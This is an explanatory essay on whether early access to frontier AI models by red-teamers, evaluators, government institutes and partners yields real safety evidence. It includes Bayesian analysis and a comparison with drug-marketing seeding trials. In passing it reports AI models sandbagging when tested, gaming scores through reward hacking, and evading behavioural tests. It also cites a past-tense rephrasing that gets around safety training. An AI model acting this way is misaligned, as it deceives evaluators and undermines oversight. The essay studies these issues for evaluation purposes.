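# Whether selective early access to frontier AI models produces real safety evidence

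## What early-access programs are and who takes part

In an early-access program, an AI developer lets selected outsiders use a model that the public cannot yet use. The outsiders may be government scientists, specialist testing organisations, academics, or companies that want the model for their own work. Nearly all of these programs concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, 2026, is one such model.

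Developers have more than one reason to give outsiders early access to their models. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) argue in *External researcher access to closed foundation models* that staff who know a system's design well tend to share its assumptions and miss its faults. Outsiders may also know things about virology or network intrusion that nobody at the company knows. OpenAI gives much the same reasons in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), and adds that it hopes to "foster trust" in its own testing. Developers also want sales, and a firm that has built a new model into its work before launch is a likely customer afterwards.

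### What a tester receives

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the three weeks before its release. OpenAI gave SecureBio a checkpoint, which is a version of a model saved at some point in its training. Developers save many checkpoints, so the one a tester sees may differ from the one users eventually get.

According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers worked with a single checkpoint under several sets of safeguards, the measures that keep a model from helping with dangerous requests. Some safeguards are built into the model by training it to refuse. Others are external, mainly classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. One variant had the biological classifiers switched off, and another had no biological safeguards of either kind. The rest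 had the full production safeguards, so they were closest to the final configuration, meaning the model with the safeguards and settings that users will get.

When a model refuses a request, testers can't tell whether it could have answered. Developers therefore sometimes train a helpful-only model, which answers every request, including harmful ones, so that testers can measure what someone could get out of the system by getting past its refusals.

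SecureBio got access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings on October 30, received updated configurations on November 6 and submitted its final report on November 13. It found that, with the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests from a benchmark on evading biological screening, whereas earlier models tested the same way had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. The variants with production safeguards had always refused these requests, so the public would have met refusals on this benchmark even without the update, but with one layer of protection instead of two.

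Outside testers usually sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract to keep what they learn confidential. The public hears about their work when the tester publishes its own report, as SecureBio did on December 2, or when the developer describes the work in a system card, the document that sets out a model's testing and risks at release. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive the people overseeing them.

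### Invited red-teamers and subject experts

The oldest of the current programs began in August 2022, about seven months before GPT-4's release, when OpenAI started recruiting individual outside experts to probe the model. It recruited more than 50, according to the GPT-4 system card. Much of their work was red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses.

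The exercise had grown by 2024. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o describes more than 100 external red-teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. From early March to late June, they tested snapshots of the model at different stages of training and safeguard development. They used an internal testing tool for the first three phases and had the full iPhone app, as an ordinary user would, only in the fourth.

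OpenAI now separates red-teaming from what it calls subject-matter expert probing. Red-teamers attack particular safeguards, while expert probers try to do realistic work in their own field and then fill in a structured survey on how much the model helped. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a helpful-only model and asked them to devise biological scenarios and run them from start to finish. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI wanted to check its claims about "novice uplift", meaning how far the model could move a motivated beginner towards carrying out the work.

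The developer chooses the participants in all of these exercises, and the public account is generally the developer's own summary in a system card. The GPT-4o card, for example, gives the number of red-teamers and where they came from. This shows how much effort went into testing, but it is much harder to infer which problems the red-teamers would have caught.

### Evaluators under contract

In November 2025, OpenAI described three forms of outside assessment: probing by experts, independent evaluation, and methodology review. The last two mostly involve organisations, often the same few: METR (which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own), Apollo Research, SecureBio, and the security firm Irregular.

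In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to assess a dangerous capability. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged tests of long-running autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, among other things. It gave the testers early checkpoints and some of its own results. Testers working on hacking and biology had versions both with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. This matters because a model may sandbag, or deliberately underperform when it detects a test, and OpenAI says some cases might show up only in the reasoning.

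In a methodology review, outsiders check the company's experiments instead of running their own. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download and retrain. To test whether a malicious user could retrain it into something much more dangerous, OpenAI tried to do so itself. Few organisations outside the big developers have the computing infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so assessors spent several weeks reading the methods and results and recommending changes. OpenAI reported which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest, which is more than most programs disclose.

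The developer again chooses the evaluator and offers to pay it. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the result and that some assessors decline the money. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that METR has said it takes no funding from frontier labs. Evaluators can often publish reports under their own names, though usually after the developer has reviewed them. Some reports are uncomfortable for the company. One in November 2026, on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development, caused alarm in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

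Outside testing differs a lot between companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, compared the outside testing of eight companies' 2025 models, partly using the companies' survey answers. OpenAI named nine outside testers for GPT-5. Google DeepMind used outside groups for Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not name them, and its own staff wrote up the results. xAI told the institute that it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

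Companies call this work "third-party" assessment, which slightly overstates its independence. Harrington and Vermeulen reserve that term for research fully independent of the developer, and use "second party" for research the developer authorises and facilitates. On their definition, almost everything in an early-access program is second-party, because nobody can test an unreleased model unless its owner gives them access. Even the embedded assessors who agreed in November 2026 to work inside OpenAI, and who are named in the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are there at its invitation.

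### Government institutes

Governments became involved next. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test models before release, partly with outside experts. The UK and the US then each set up a public body able to do some of that testing. The UK body, now called the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

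CAISI works through agreements with developers. It signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated the terms, MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. CAISI says in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. This is deep access by the field's standards, but the announcement gives no results from the evaluations, and classified work may never produce public ones.

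The British institute has recently disclosed more about its testing. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a trial on Zero Energy, a practice network modelled on a well-defended company's, with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and it warns that the results do not describe the model as the public uses it. The results do show how much depends on those safeguards working.

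In June 2026, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to certain powerful models up to 30 days before any other partner. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials finalized the accompanying hacking tests in August but did not immediately explain how they would report the results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later noted that the framework was still unpublished.

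The European Union comes closest to requiring independent evaluation. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is demonstrably no riskier than one already assessed or the company cannot find an evaluator despite reasonable efforts.

### Safety researchers who apply

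In the programs above, the developer decides whom to approach. In December 2024, OpenAI took a more open approach by inviting safety and security researchers to apply for early access to its next frontier models. It made the offer as part of "12 Days of OpenAI", a series of daily announcements that also included new products.

OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* describes two broad kinds of work that successful applicants could pursue. They could build evaluations for dangerous capabilities, whether new or already identified by others, or develop controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, might cause serious harm without further protections. OpenAI asked them to concentrate on scenarios that were impossible with widely used models and tools, which is sensible because studying harms that existing tools already allow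 would reveal little about the new model. Its examples of relevant research were a comparison of AI agents with human experts at AI research, tests for scheming, and AgentHarm, a benchmark of how readily AI agents carry out harmful tasks.

OpenAI said its early-access program was "not a replacement" for formal safety testing or red-teaming. The company said it already had internal tests, a standing Red Teaming Network, contracted organisations, and the British and American AI safety institutes. Applications to the program closed on January 10, 2025.

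The announcement contains no criteria for choosing among applicants and no commitment about what they could publish. An open call widens the pool of possible participants and probably brings in some ideas that the company would not have thought to commission, but the company still decides who gets access. Harrington and Vermeulen had complained a few months earlier that developers, as gatekeepers, can favour research that fits their own priorities or threatens their business less. A call for applications with no published criteria does not address that complaint.

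### Commercial partners

The last group is mainly customers and business partners, who use an unreleased model for their own work in an arrangement often called a preview. The best-known recent case is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave chosen organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Partners may well find faults by chance, and some have better security teams than any evaluator. But their aim is to get their own work done, and nobody has necessarily asked them to look for reasons not to release the model.

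Traditionally, developers alone chose their early-access partners. Under Executive Order 14409, the voluntary framework is also meant to let developers and officials jointly select "trusted partners" for early access, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* raised the concern that the government could favour certain companies. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so outsiders cannot judge whether a given company should qualify. The order also does not require partners to report their findings publicly.

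### What a reader learns

Each kind of early-access program can serve both safety and marketing, so a reader can't simply trust the evaluators' reports and discount the customers' praise. SecureBio's testing found a flaw for OpenAI to fix before launch. Fifteen days after launch, it also gave the company a public assessment by a credible outside organisation, which reported that the flaw was gone. That assessment would have been useful to OpenAI even if the testing had been poor. Curi notes that parts of today's evaluation system grew out of efforts to market new models.

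More access does not settle the matter either. By September 2026 the leading companies had promised outside evaluators a closer look at their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), a commentary published that month, states the objection in its title. The same early-access program can find flaws, win customers and build a reputation, so it is unclear what readers learn about a new model's safety when its developer announces that outsiders have had early use of it.

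## What makes a tester's finding evidence about safety

Safety evidence is an observation that should change a careful reader's estimate of how likely a model is to cause serious harm. News that 100 experts have tried a model provides little such evidence, because a developer could announce the same thing about a dangerous model as about a safe one. SecureBio's finding that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests about evading biological screening is clearly safety evidence, because a model with sound refusal training would not have behaved that way.

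Statisticians express this as a ratio, the probability of the observation if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptably safe. A ratio of 1 means that the observation is no evidence, however much work went into producing it. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the ratio for common kinds of safety test and finds that the same clean result can be strong evidence about one sort of harm and almost no evidence about another.

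### Existence, frequency and absence

A tester's report might support the claim that a serious flaw exists, that it occurs at a certain rate, or that no serious flaw remains. These claims need very different amounts of evidence.

One success is enough to show that a flaw exists. If a red-teamer can repeatedly get a model to give instructions for making a nerve agent, the safeguards can fail, even if the model refused a thousand earlier requests. The tester still has to check that the instructions would work, since a model may comply with a dangerous request but get the chemistry wrong.

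Failed attempts don't accumulate as evidence in the same way. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that people can observe a computer system being insecure but never being secure, because security is partly a claim about attacks that haven't happened yet. Herley mentions using a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't show that the password is strong.

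A claim about how often a model fails needs a count of failures, a count of trials, and a clear definition of a trial. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic used 328 prompts and reported that on four of them, about 1.2%, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of bad responses among the 1,640. It therefore omits the failure rate per response, which matters most to users because they receive individual responses.

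People deciding on a release would most like to know that no serious flaw remains, but that claim is the hardest to support. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls AI alignment "an evidence-of-absence problem" and accepts that no finite set of tests can solve it completely, because there is effectively no limit to what people can ask a general-purpose model. In practice, testers have to make a narrower claim, that a certain kind of attacker with a certain budget would probably not find a certain kind of flaw.

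Pessimists should be specific too because, as Herley shows, a prediction that a system will be broken can never be proved wrong if it has no date.

### What a lack of bad news is worth

Readers of a system card know less than the testers, often only that outsiders had early access and that nobody has reported an adverse finding (a test result that counts against the model's safety or its safeguards). How much should this reassure them?

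Let p be the chance, before any testing, that the model has a serious flaw. Let d be the detection probability, which is the chance that the testing finds the flaw if it is there. Let q be the chance that an adverse finding reaches the public. If there is a flaw, the public hears about it with probability dq and does not hear about it with probability 1 − dq. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new information, then gives the chance p′ that a serious flaw exists after no adverse finding has appeared:

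p′ = p(1 − dq) / [p(1 − dq) + (1 − p)]

The numerator is the chance that the model has a flaw and the public doesn't hear about it. The denominator is the numerator plus the chance that the model has no flaw.

The formula ignores false alarms. Epidemiologists usually make the same simplification when they try to show that a country is free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains that when an infection is rare or absent, officials follow up every positive result until they have confirmed or dismissed it. A red-teamer who reproduces a failure and checks that the output is dangerous does much the same.

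To illustrate the formula with hypothetical numbers, suppose 300 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw, so p = 0.3.

- With d = 0.8 and q = 1, testers find 240 of the 300 flaws and the public hears about all of them. That leaves 760 models with no bad news, of which 60 are flawed, or about 8%.
- With d = 0.8 and q = 0.25, testers find the same 240 flaws but the public hears about only 60. Now 940 models have no bad news and 240 of them are flawed, or about 26%.
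- With d = 0.2 and q = 1, testers find just 60 flaws and the public hears about all 60. Again 240 of the 940 remaining models are flawed, or about 26%.

Weak testing and suppressed results damage the public evidence equally. A clean public record multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − dq, where d is the chance that testers find a flaw if there is one and q is the chance that their finding is published. If a developer gives testers excellent access but blocks three in four adverse findings, readers are no better informed than if it had published every finding but testers had been a quarter as likely to find a flaw. A high value of d or q also can't easily make up for a low value of the other. To cut the odds tenfold, dq must be at least 0.9, which requires both d and q to be at least 0.9.

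The developer is in a better position than the public because it may see findings that the public never does. If it quietly fixed every flaw its testers found, only the 60 undetected flaws in the second case above would remain among the 940 models, or about 6% instead of 26%. So a company can suppress findings and still release a safe model. But readers can't tell whether it made the fixes, and they would be unwise to assume that it did.

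It also helps to know how many testers have reported anything. In an example from *Missing data as data*, 99% of a population reporting no burglaries is better evidence that burglary is rare than only 10% reporting none. Similarly, if a developer names nine outside testers and two publish clean reports, readers have results from only two of the nine.

### A detection probability belongs to a particular flaw

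Veterinary scientists have made this calculation with real data. In *Combining information from surveys of several species*, Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011) studied a fox tapeworm that can cause a fatal disease in humans. Nobody had detected it in Sweden, Finland or mainland Norway. The researchers started from even odds that each country had the parasite, then accounted for ten years of negative tests on foxes, pigs, rodents and other animals, as well as the risk of new introductions.

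Some of those tests provided very little evidence. Detecting the parasite in a pig required a meat inspector to notice the damage to its liver (about a 10% chance) and send a sample to a laboratory (about 20%), and the laboratory then had to recognise the parasite (at best 50%). The chance of all three was under 1%. Swedish inspectors examined about 88,000 pigs over the decade, yet in any given year the pig inspections had less than a 1% chance of detecting the parasite even if it was in the country. Similarly, the number of red-teamers given in a system card doesn't show how likely they were to find a problem.

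The tests on foxes were much better, and overall the model gave a 99% probability that Sweden was free of the tapeworm at the end of 2009. The study was published in February 2011, the same month the parasite was found in Sweden. *A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method* (Isaksson, Hagström and colleagues, 2014) reports that subsequent tests on 2,985 foxes showed about 0.1% were infected.

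The calculation wasn't necessarily wrong. It assumed that at least 1% of foxes would have the parasite if it was present, and Wahlström and colleagues had warned that it might already be established at a lower level. When they assumed 0.05% instead, the probability that Sweden was free of the parasite fell from 99% to 54%. A reader who remembered only the 99% figure, and not the assumption behind it, would have been badly misled.

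An AI test, likewise, might have an 80% chance of finding a flaw that affects one request in 100, but almost no chance of finding one that affects one in 100,000. A value for d therefore means little unless the tester also says what kind of flaw it applies to.

### The rule of three, and attackers who search

Testers who see no failures in n random trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". If the true failure rate is r, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives roughly 3/n. Any higher rate would produce a clean run less than one time in 20.

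So 300 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 1%. Kaur applies the exact version of the rule to a test the size of AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that passes all 520 could still fail as often as once in 174 similar requests, or about 5,700 times in a million.

Kaur also calculates how likely a flawed model is to pass with a clean sheet:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
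|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Suites of this size are adequate for detecting common failures but far too small for very rare ones. Kaur is partly arguing against people who dismiss benchmarks altogether, and the top row supports that argument. If a model fails on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, a run of 520 prompts with no failures is stronger evidence for the lower rate than a run with one failure.

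Many prompts in real benchmarks are variations on each other, so the benchmarks are less informative than their size suggests. If 520 prompts come in families of ten, with a mild correlation within each family, Kaur's correction reduces them to the equivalent of about 270 independent prompts.

A bigger problem is that the rule of three assumes random trials, drawn from the same population of requests that the claim is about. This may be reasonable for accidents among ordinary users, but attackers search for a phrasing that works and then reuse it. A test of 100,000 prompts could easily miss a flaw that affects one random request in a million, yet attackers who found that flaw might succeed almost every time they used it. The search can also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that putting a harmful request into the past tense can get around a model's safety training.

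Medical researchers use the rule of three for side effects, where no opponent is involved. Even so, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing drug studies, advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long, before drawing conclusions from a report of "zero events".

An AI system may sometimes try to defeat the test itself. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) uses a formal model of testing to argue that behavioural tests can show that a system has at least a certain level of ability, but cannot set an upper limit unless the system cooperates. A system that can detect every distinction its evaluator can is able to behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. More prompts won't solve this, but an evaluator that can detect more distinctions might.

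### Matching the test to the claim

Testers can avoid some of these mistakes by deciding beforehand what a test should show. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims about what a model can do, how models compare, and how well safeguards hold up. Each kind of claim needs a different "harness", OpenAI's word for the software around a model that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after mistakes.

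For a claim about capability, testers should use the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably put together. A poor harness or a small computing budget can make a dangerous model look harmless. OpenAI cites a hacking test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave models ten times the budget and performance rose by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. OpenAI says testers should report the score as a lower bound when performance is still rising with the budget.

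A comparison between models needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for each model. The harness should also be the same, or come from a standard set the testers chose in advance, even if this means some models do less well than they could.

OpenAI advises that safeguard testing "should match the adversary". If a developer claims that its safeguards can withstand experts, testers should mount the strongest attack that experts could plausibly manage on a stated budget, including any software they would build for it. Trying a few clever prompts shows only whether the safeguards can withstand people who do no more than that. OpenAI adds that too generous a budget can exaggerate the danger, which is true, though developers have an obvious interest in pointing it out.

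The tested configuration has to match as well. SecureBio's tests with the classifiers off, for example, could not show what the public would meet.

Finally, OpenAI asks testers to check whether something has distorted the score. A model may refuse a task it could do, deliberately underperform, or have seen the answers in training. It may also get credit by taking a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes that involved reward hacking.

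This is good advice, and a report that followed it would be much more useful than a count of testers. But the list of things to report does not include how often the method finds a flaw that is really there, or whether the developer could block publication, so readers would still have to guess both d and q. OpenAI also says that it has not tried to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment (roughly, a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions), so testers have less guidance for claims about it.

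### What expert probing adds

One might object that it would be silly to ask for a detection probability before good red-teaming. An expert may play with a model for a few days, follow a hunch, and find a flaw that nobody had thought to test for. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) similarly argues that claims about computer security should improve through counterexamples, much as scientific theories do.

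I think it is fair to grant all of this for the flaws that experts do find.

A counterexample to a safety claim is evidence even if no one knows how many attempts the expert made. A written account of how the expert found it may be more useful than any score, because other testers can use it to decide where to look.

When an expert finds nothing, readers can't judge what that result is worth unless they know d, the chance that the expert would have found a problem if there had been one. Skill raises d, so a skilled tester's failure to find anything is stronger evidence. In the tapeworm study, experienced biologists dissected the Finnish voles and laymen dissected the Swedish rodents. Wahlström and colleagues estimated that the biologists had about a 90% chance of spotting an infected animal, compared with about 9% for the laymen.

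Kaur makes the same point about red-teaming with a made-up example in which an expert's campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 requests. If the chance of a serious flaw starts at 30%, and the expert publishes whatever happens, the failure brings that chance down to under 5%. But if the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would only bring the chance down to about 22%. A high success rate against dangerous models is therefore not enough, because the campaign also has to succeed less often against acceptable ones.

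Kaur sets two conditions for treating a tester's finding as evidence about safety. First, an expert who tries 100 prompts, choosing each in light of the last, must count them as one trial. Repeating the trial means starting from scratch, ideally with a different expert. Second, testers need to measure their success rate by running the same campaign on a model they know has the dangerous capability. Kaur says that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

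Even this check works only for dangers that somebody already knows about, so it can't fully measure how well an expert finds new ones. That is a good reason to give experts time to explore, but it doesn't make their failure to find anything easier to interpret.

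## Seeding trials: research used to promote a drug

A seeding trial is a clinical study presented as research but run mainly to get the participating doctors used to prescribing a drug. Drug companies have sometimes run such trials, so anyone judging what a test result is worth can't take for granted that the test was run to get a result.

According to Kang, in *Clinical Trials Were Used as Marketing Ploys for Gabapentin and Other Drugs* (2026), the term "seeding trial" entered the medical literature in 1994, when David Kessler, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and his colleagues described trials that seemed to have little purpose except to entice doctors into prescribing new drugs. Companies have no reason to admit to this, so for years critics had little more than suspicion, until lawsuits brought out internal documents about Merck's ADVANTAGE trial of the painkiller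 Vioxx and Parke-Davis's STEPS trial of the epilepsy drug Neurontin.

### How a seeding trial works

The number of clinics in an ordinary trial depends on how many patients the researchers need, but in a seeding trial, Kang explains, it depends on how many doctors the company wants to reach. The company recruits hundreds of practising doctors, sometimes choosing them for how much they prescribe rather than for their research experience, and each doctor enrols only a few patients. Harold Sox and Drummond Rennie argue in *Seeding Trials* (2008), an editorial in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, that a few large medical centres could answer the same research question much more efficiently.

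The company tells a doctor that he is an opinion leader, gives him the title of "investigator", and pays him a consulting fee plus a fee for each patient he enrols. Sox and Rennie think that this gives him a stake in the drug's future, and that he starts praising it to patients and colleagues without realising that he is helping to market it.

The trial also needs a research question that looks respectable to an institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people. The company prefers an easy question and doesn't much care whether the answer is interesting. Kang's examples are whether patients like the taste of a new formulation and how quickly a drug dissolves in the stomach. Many of these studies are phase 4 trials, which companies run after a drug's approval, when regulators look less closely.

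Finally, the company checks what the doctors prescribe afterwards. It can track their prescriptions for its own drug and competing ones, and compare them with those of doctors who did not take part. The trial then contains a second experiment, with doctors as the subjects and sales as the outcome. Egilman (2009), a physician at Brown University who testifies for patients suing drug and device makers, calls the doctors "the real subjects of these studies" and says that no patient would agree to join a trial with that aim.

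Sox and Rennie conclude that seeding trials can happen only because the company hides their purpose from everyone who could refuse. Review boards would be unlikely to let a company put patients at risk to influence prescribing, and few doctors or patients would volunteer if they knew.

### Merck's ADVANTAGE trial

Vioxx (rofecoxib) went on sale in 1999. It belonged to a new class of painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors, which drug companies hoped would be easier on the stomach than older drugs such as naproxen. Its maker, Merck, was the second company to enter this market and needed to win doctors over quickly.

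ADVANTAGE compared Vioxx with naproxen in people with osteoarthritis. Merck enrolled 2,785 patients on Vioxx and 2,772 on naproxen through 600 investigators, according to MM+M, a trade magazine for medical marketers. That is about nine patients per investigator. The trial was randomised and double-blind, so chance decided which drug each patient took, and neither patients nor doctors knew which it was. After three months, 5.9% of the Vioxx patients had stopped taking their drug, compared with 8.1% of the naproxen patients, a difference of about one patient in 45.

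The *Annals* published these results in October 2003. Its editors thought doctors would be interested in how few patients stopped taking either drug, and how little the two drugs differed. According to Sox and Rennie, nobody told the journal the trial's real purpose. The editors found out from a letter by Egilman, who was a consultant to lawyers suing Merck and had read the company's e-mails about the trial.

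Egilman then joined three other researchers in a fuller study, *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial* (Hill, Ross and colleagues, 2008), based on Merck correspondence, reports and presentations from two lawsuits, *Cona v. Merck* and *McDarby v. Merck*. The researchers searched a database for terms such as "seeding trial" and "marketing", read about 2,000 documents and identified about 100 relevant ones, according to *Bad seed?*, a news report on the study.

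They concluded that Merck's marketing division had designed the trial to meet a marketing objective. The division also collected, analyzed and disseminated the scientific data. A document nominating marketing employees for an award for their work on ADVANTAGE said that one objective was to give "a key physician group" experience of the product, in order "to accelerate uptake of Vioxx". In an e-mail quoted in Pink Sheet's *Merck denys Vioxx seeding study claims*, a member of the marketing division wrote that ADVANTAGE "may be a seeding study" but suggested not calling it one.

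Hill told ABC7 New York that the doctors in the trial received a kit on how to talk to other doctors about Vioxx. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, after the FDA approved the drug, Merck closely tracked how many prescriptions the investigators wrote for Vioxx and for a competing drug, and compared their prescribing with a control group's. Sox and Rennie write that this result seems to have interested Merck most. They also note that, despite the mass of documents, Hill and colleagues found few details of how the marketing division ran the trial.

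The patients, investigators and review boards did not know that the trial had a marketing purpose. Readers of the *Annals* also could not tell who had written the paper. Its first author was Jeffrey Lisse, an academic, but *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, quotes him as saying that Merck designed, paid for and ran the trial, and wrote the first draft of the paper before sending it to him for editing.

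The paper also left out some patients' deaths, including that of a woman whose death Merck staff had debated. When a reporter asked Lisse about her, he replied that he had gone with "the cardiovascular data that was presented to me". Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004. By one estimate, the drug may have caused up to 120,000 heart attacks and other cardiovascular events in the United States, many of them fatal. According to Kang, Merck faced about 30,000 lawsuits and paid nearly $5 billion in compensation.

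ADVANTAGE was a randomised, blinded comparison of more than 5,500 people, and such a trial can reveal a good deal about a drug's harms, whatever the sponsor wanted from it. It did collect safety information from patients, but some of the most important information did not reach the journal's readers.

### Merck's defence

Merck denied that ADVANTAGE was a seeding trial. In an open letter to the *Annals*, it said the trial was double-blind, randomised and controlled, and had "a legitimate scientific purpose", which was to answer open questions about using Vioxx to treat osteoarthritis in primary care. Jonathan Edelman, head of scientific affairs at Merck Research Laboratories, objected that Hill and colleagues had relied on a limited selection of documents and had blurred the line between Merck's scientific and marketing departments. A company spokesman, Ron Rogers, accused them of cherry-picking.

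The complaint about selection has some force, because a search for the word "marketing" will turn up marketing memos at any drug company. Hill and colleagues themselves say that the legal documents give an incomplete picture of one company's conduct. Two of them, Egilman and Ross, had also been paid consultants for plaintiffs suing Merck over Vioxx. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, answered that they had disclosed this conflict of interest in their paper, whereas the purpose of ADVANTAGE had not been disclosed.

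The award form is enough to establish that the marketing aim existed, even if a biased search missed many other documents. The selection matters more for judging how far Merck's scientists also wanted the trial for its own sake. The evidence on that doesn't help the company much, since the Los Angeles Times (2008) reported that Edward Scolnick, Merck's head of research, had objected to studies of this kind.

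Merck described the design accurately, but that does not settle why it ran the trial. A better defence is that the question was worth asking. Hill disagreed because another Merck trial, VIGOR, was already examining how Vioxx affected the stomach and gut, and its results came out in 2000. But VIGOR's patients had rheumatoid arthritis, which left something to learn about people with osteoarthritis who see a family doctor. Researchers with no connection to Merck have also called for more trials in primary care, where patients tend to be less severely ill than in hospitals. A reasonable reader could accept that ADVANTAGE addressed a modest but real question, though that would not explain why the marketing division was in charge of the trial.

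### The STEPS trial of Neurontin

Parke-Davis sold Neurontin (gabapentin) as an additional treatment for partial seizures that other drugs did not fully control. After the drug's approval, the company ran the Study of Neurontin: Titrate to Effect, Profile of Safety (STEPS). The stated aim was to study the drug's effectiveness, safety, tolerability, effect on quality of life, and best dose. "Titrate to effect" means raising a patient's dose until the drug works, and the consent form described daily doses from 900 to 3,600 milligrams.

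STEPS was much weaker research than ADVANTAGE. Everyone knew which drug the patients were taking, and there was no control group, so researchers couldn't easily tell whether the drug had caused any improvements or side effects. Parke-Davis recruited 772 investigators for 2,759 patients, fewer than four each, according to Psychiatric News' *When Drug Marketing Masqueraded as Scientific Study* (2011). Many of the investigators had little research experience.

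Krumholz, Egilman and Ross described the trial in 2011, again using documents from lawsuits. They found that Parke-Davis had monitored the investigators' prescribing during and after the trial through its own Precision Marketing Department and an outside data company, IMS Health. Parke-Davis told neither the investigators nor the patients about this. In June 1996, before any clinical results from the trial had come out, a memo from the company's "Epilepsy Marketing Team" reported that investigators were giving Neurontin a larger share of their prescriptions and using more of the 400-milligram capsules. Several of the company's strategic plans treated the trial itself, rather than its potential findings, as a key way to promote the drug.

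The protocol suited this purpose well, because doctors who raised doses for the trial were practising a habit that would sell more of the drug.

MDedge's *Details of 'Unethical' Gabapentin Trial Revealed* reports that prescribing rose by 38% and the average dose by 10% after a briefing for the trial. Figures like these are hard to interpret on their own, since prescriptions for a fairly new drug are often rising anyway. Parke-Davis seems to have understood this, because it also compared its investigators with neurologists who had not taken part. That comparison helped it measure the trial's effect on doctors, but the trial had no comparison group for measuring the drug's effect on patients.

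STEPS led to two generally favourable papers, one in *Epilepsia* on how well the drug worked and one in *Seizure* on its safety. Publication in a specialist journal therefore doesn't guarantee that a study's sponsor cared about its findings.

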